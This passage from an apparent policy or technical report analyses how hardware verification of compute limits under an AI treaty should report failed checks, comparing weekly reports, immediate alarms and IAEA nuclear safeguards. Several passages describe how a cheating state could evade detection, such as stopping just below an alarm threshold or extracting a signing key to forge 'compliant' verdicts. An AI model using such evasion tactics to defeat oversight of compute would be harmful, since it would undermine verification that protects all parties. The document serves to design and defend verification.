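Combining the results into one verdict does not reduce the chance of detection, provided a single failed check is enough to fail the site. But a single mistaken failure then also fails the site. Suppose each check of one chip for one hour has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly failing. With 100 chips examined in each selected hour, the site would have nearly one false alarm a year. If the hardware examined all 16,384 chips, about three in four weekly reports would be false alarms.

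The site could ignore small numbers of failures, but this would also help cheats. If the site failed only when at least two selected hours in the same week failed, the chance of catching the 300-hour violation would drop from 95% to 63–69%, depending on the day the violation began.

A better solution is for the hardware to repeat a failed check before the results are published on Sunday, which it can do because the prover has stored the records. A random fault will probably not happen twice, but a real violation will fail the check again. The delay therefore helps the verifier too, although repeating a check does not help if the checking software contains a mistake.

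The verifier would learn from a failed verdict that something went wrong at a certain site in a certain week, but not on which chips. Cankaya's design would be more specific, because a failed check could point the verifier to the hashes of the suspicious data. That detail would make an investigation easier but also reveal when the suspicious work took place. The parties could instead disclose details in stages, and Cankaya wants them to agree in advance on a procedure that requires increasing disclosure until it is clear whether a technical error or malice caused the failure.

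### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA bases its deadlines on the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, and some mixtures and scrap | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
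| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Critics call these intervals outdated because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster than was possible when the IAEA set them.

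More recently, the IAEA has looked at a state's whole route to a bomb. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts estimate the length of each possible route. Short routes and those involving the most sensitive materials get higher detection goals and more frequent checks.

A treaty on AI could set its deadlines in a similar way. The cluster in the running example needs about 177 days to reach the limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so it could complete at most 4% of the limit during a week's delay. A cluster ten times as large would reach the limit in 18 days and could complete up to 40% of it in a week. The tolerable delay therefore shrinks as clusters grow and training methods improve. A fixed deadline could become outdated, as critics say the nuclear ones have.

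Nuclear safeguards also combine slow reports with surprise checks. States must report changes in their nuclear inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, so a change on 1 January may not appear in a report until early March. To cover the gap, some fuel factories send details of their operations, often daily, to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors arrive at random and at short notice to compare the entries with what is in the building. Baker adds that operators must keep certain materials on site for a set time after declaring them, so that inspectors can check them.

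Like the hourly hashes, the mailbox makes the operator commit itself before it knows what the inspectors will examine. But the IAEA can read the mailbox, whereas a hash hides its contents. The 30-day allowance also exists for reporting and was not designed to conceal activity.

Uranium enrichment plants are a closer parallel to the problem of a spying verifier, because the layout and design of their centrifuges are sensitive. At some plants, IAEA inspectors are allowed to enter the centrifuge halls unannounced, but only a limited number of times. How often they can enter and what they can do there depend on the plant. These rules are meant to let inspectors detect in good time whether enough uranium for a bomb has been diverted, while protecting the technology.

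Some monitoring equipment sends its data directly to the IAEA, which is known as remote transmission. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved its routine use at reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Encryption ensures that only authorised IAEA staff can read the data. The equipment also regularly reports on its own condition, so that the IAEA can detect a breakdown or tampering in time to act. The IAEA's definition of remote transmission requires security and reliability but not a deliberate delay. Encryption protects the state from outsiders, but the state still relies on the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. Rival states that verify each other directly cannot rely on such confidentiality, so they may need delays as well as encryption.

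### Stopping the work instead of speeding up the report

Another idea from nuclear safeguards is to require a check before an irreversible step. Before an operator welds shut a canister of used fuel for long-term storage, an automatic system can confirm that the operator's declarations match the sensor data. If they do not, the operator can correct the problem while the fuel is still accessible.

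The equivalent for AI would be to keep a finished model in the data centre until its records had passed inspection. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar scheme, in which hardware encrypts all outgoing data so that verification can happen later and elsewhere. The licences described earlier could also block a forbidden job before it starts.

With such controls, the secure element could halt a forbidden job immediately but report it to the verifier only on Sunday. The verifier would lose little by waiting because the work had stopped. This works only if the prover has not defeated the hardware. The halt would also warn a cheating prover before the report went out, so the secure element would have to preserve the evidence until then.

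### Should a failed check trigger an immediate alarm?

An immediate alarm gives a violator less time than a delayed report does, which matters most if somebody has broken into the hardware. A prover that began extracting a secure element's signing key on Monday, as in the attack on YubiKeys described earlier, could use the key to sign a false "compliant" verdict on Sunday.

However, an alarm reveals when the failure happened. An alarm that could go off in any minute of the week carries up to 13.3 bits about its timing, while a weekly report reveals only the week. An honest prover leaks this information with every false alarm. Hasty alarms can also have political consequences. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of escalating on ambiguous evidence. According to Baker, when the IAEA finds an anomaly, it normally first asks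 the state to explain it, and may then repeat measurements or ask for wider access.

A compromise would be to report only serious failures ahead of the weekly schedule. Whether a failure can wait depends partly on whether the evidence will still exist on Sunday and how much harm the violator could do by then. A break-in warrants an early report because the intruder may erase the evidence and take control of later reports. A suspicious hour in the stored records can usually wait, since its hash is already fixed.

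Even a serious alarm need not go out at the moment of the failure. Every hour, the site could send an encrypted message of fixed length that normally means "no serious failure". An outsider would see no difference if the message reported a failure instead, and the verifier would learn only the hour in which the failure happened.

The next table compares the three policies. It assumes that an honest site has a false routine failure once a month and a false serious failure once every ten years, both at random times. The leakage figures are upper bounds, because most of the bits they count would reveal only random faults.

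| Policy | Longest wait, routine failure | Longest wait, serious failure | Most bits leaked by false alarms each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every failure within the hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | About 133 |
| Report every failure weekly | 7 days | 7 days | About 38 |
| Report serious failures within the hour, others weekly | 7 days | 1 hour | About 40 |

The middle option gives almost all the privacy of weekly reports because serious false alarms are so rare. Repeating failed checks before Sunday would lower the last two figures further.

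The weak point is the definition of "serious". If the treaty reserved immediate alarms for runs more than 10% over the limit, a cheat could avoid them by stopping at 9%. If only one kind of event triggered an alarm, the alarm would reveal exactly what had happened. The parties would have to list several kinds of event that hardware can identify without human judgement, and use the same signal for all of them. The verifier's equipment might also raise false alarms whose timing carries a message, so false alarms would need to count towards the agreed fault budget.

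### Agreeing on a delay and a leakage rate

Suppose the parties agree that a secret training run becomes dangerous after 35 days, and that investigating and responding take 14 days. That leaves 21 days to detect the run. If the verifier wants a 95% chance of detecting it in that time, the longest acceptable gap between reports depends on how many hours the hardware checks.

| Share of hours checked | Time for a 95% chance of selecting a guilty hour | Longest permitted gap between reports |
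|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 days | 8.5 days |
| 2% | 6 days | 15 days |
| 5% | 2.5 days | 18.5 days |
| 10% | 1 day | 20 days |

Doubling the checks from 1% to 2% of hours lets the site report every two weeks instead of every week. Under the fixed-slot scheme, where each report has three possible outcomes, this halves the maximum leakage from about 82 bits a year to 41. The prover can therefore reduce leakage by running more checks, which take place inside the site and require no extra messages. The gains shrink at higher rates, and going from 5% to 10% would double the amount of checking but allow only another day and a half between reports.

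The verifier also has to choose how certain it needs to be, such as 95%. Harack and colleagues treat this as a political decision and note that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. The IAEA commonly uses verification levels of 20%, 50% and 90%, and Baker reports a target of 90% to 95% for the most sensitive nuclear material. The IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm in its material accounting at around 1%.

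To limit leakage, the parties could set a yearly cap in bits and list the facts the prover most wants to protect. Both sides could then test whether their own experts can infer those facts from simulated reports. Each state would be both prover and verifier, so any demand it made for faster reports would apply to its own data centres too. That should discourage extreme demands, although a state with many more sites would have more to lose.

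Rivals have agreed to fixed annual allowances before. START I, a 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, banned concealing data from missile test flights but allowed 11 exceptions a year. Baker also reports that three treaties between Washington and Moscow set quotas of 10 to 28 inspections a year. An AI treaty could similarly let each side postpone a few reports a year without giving a reason. Harack and colleagues warn that the number and size of exemptions can themselves reveal information, such as how much computing power goes to the military. Which reports a side postponed could also be revealing, unless it always used its full allowance and picked some of the reports at random.

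Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic escrow, in which a state commits to information now and reveals it later. With this arrangement, the parties could begin with a long delay and shorten it as they gain confidence. During the delay, the verifier would need to open some randomly chosen records, because otherwise a false record might go unnoticed until the delay ended.
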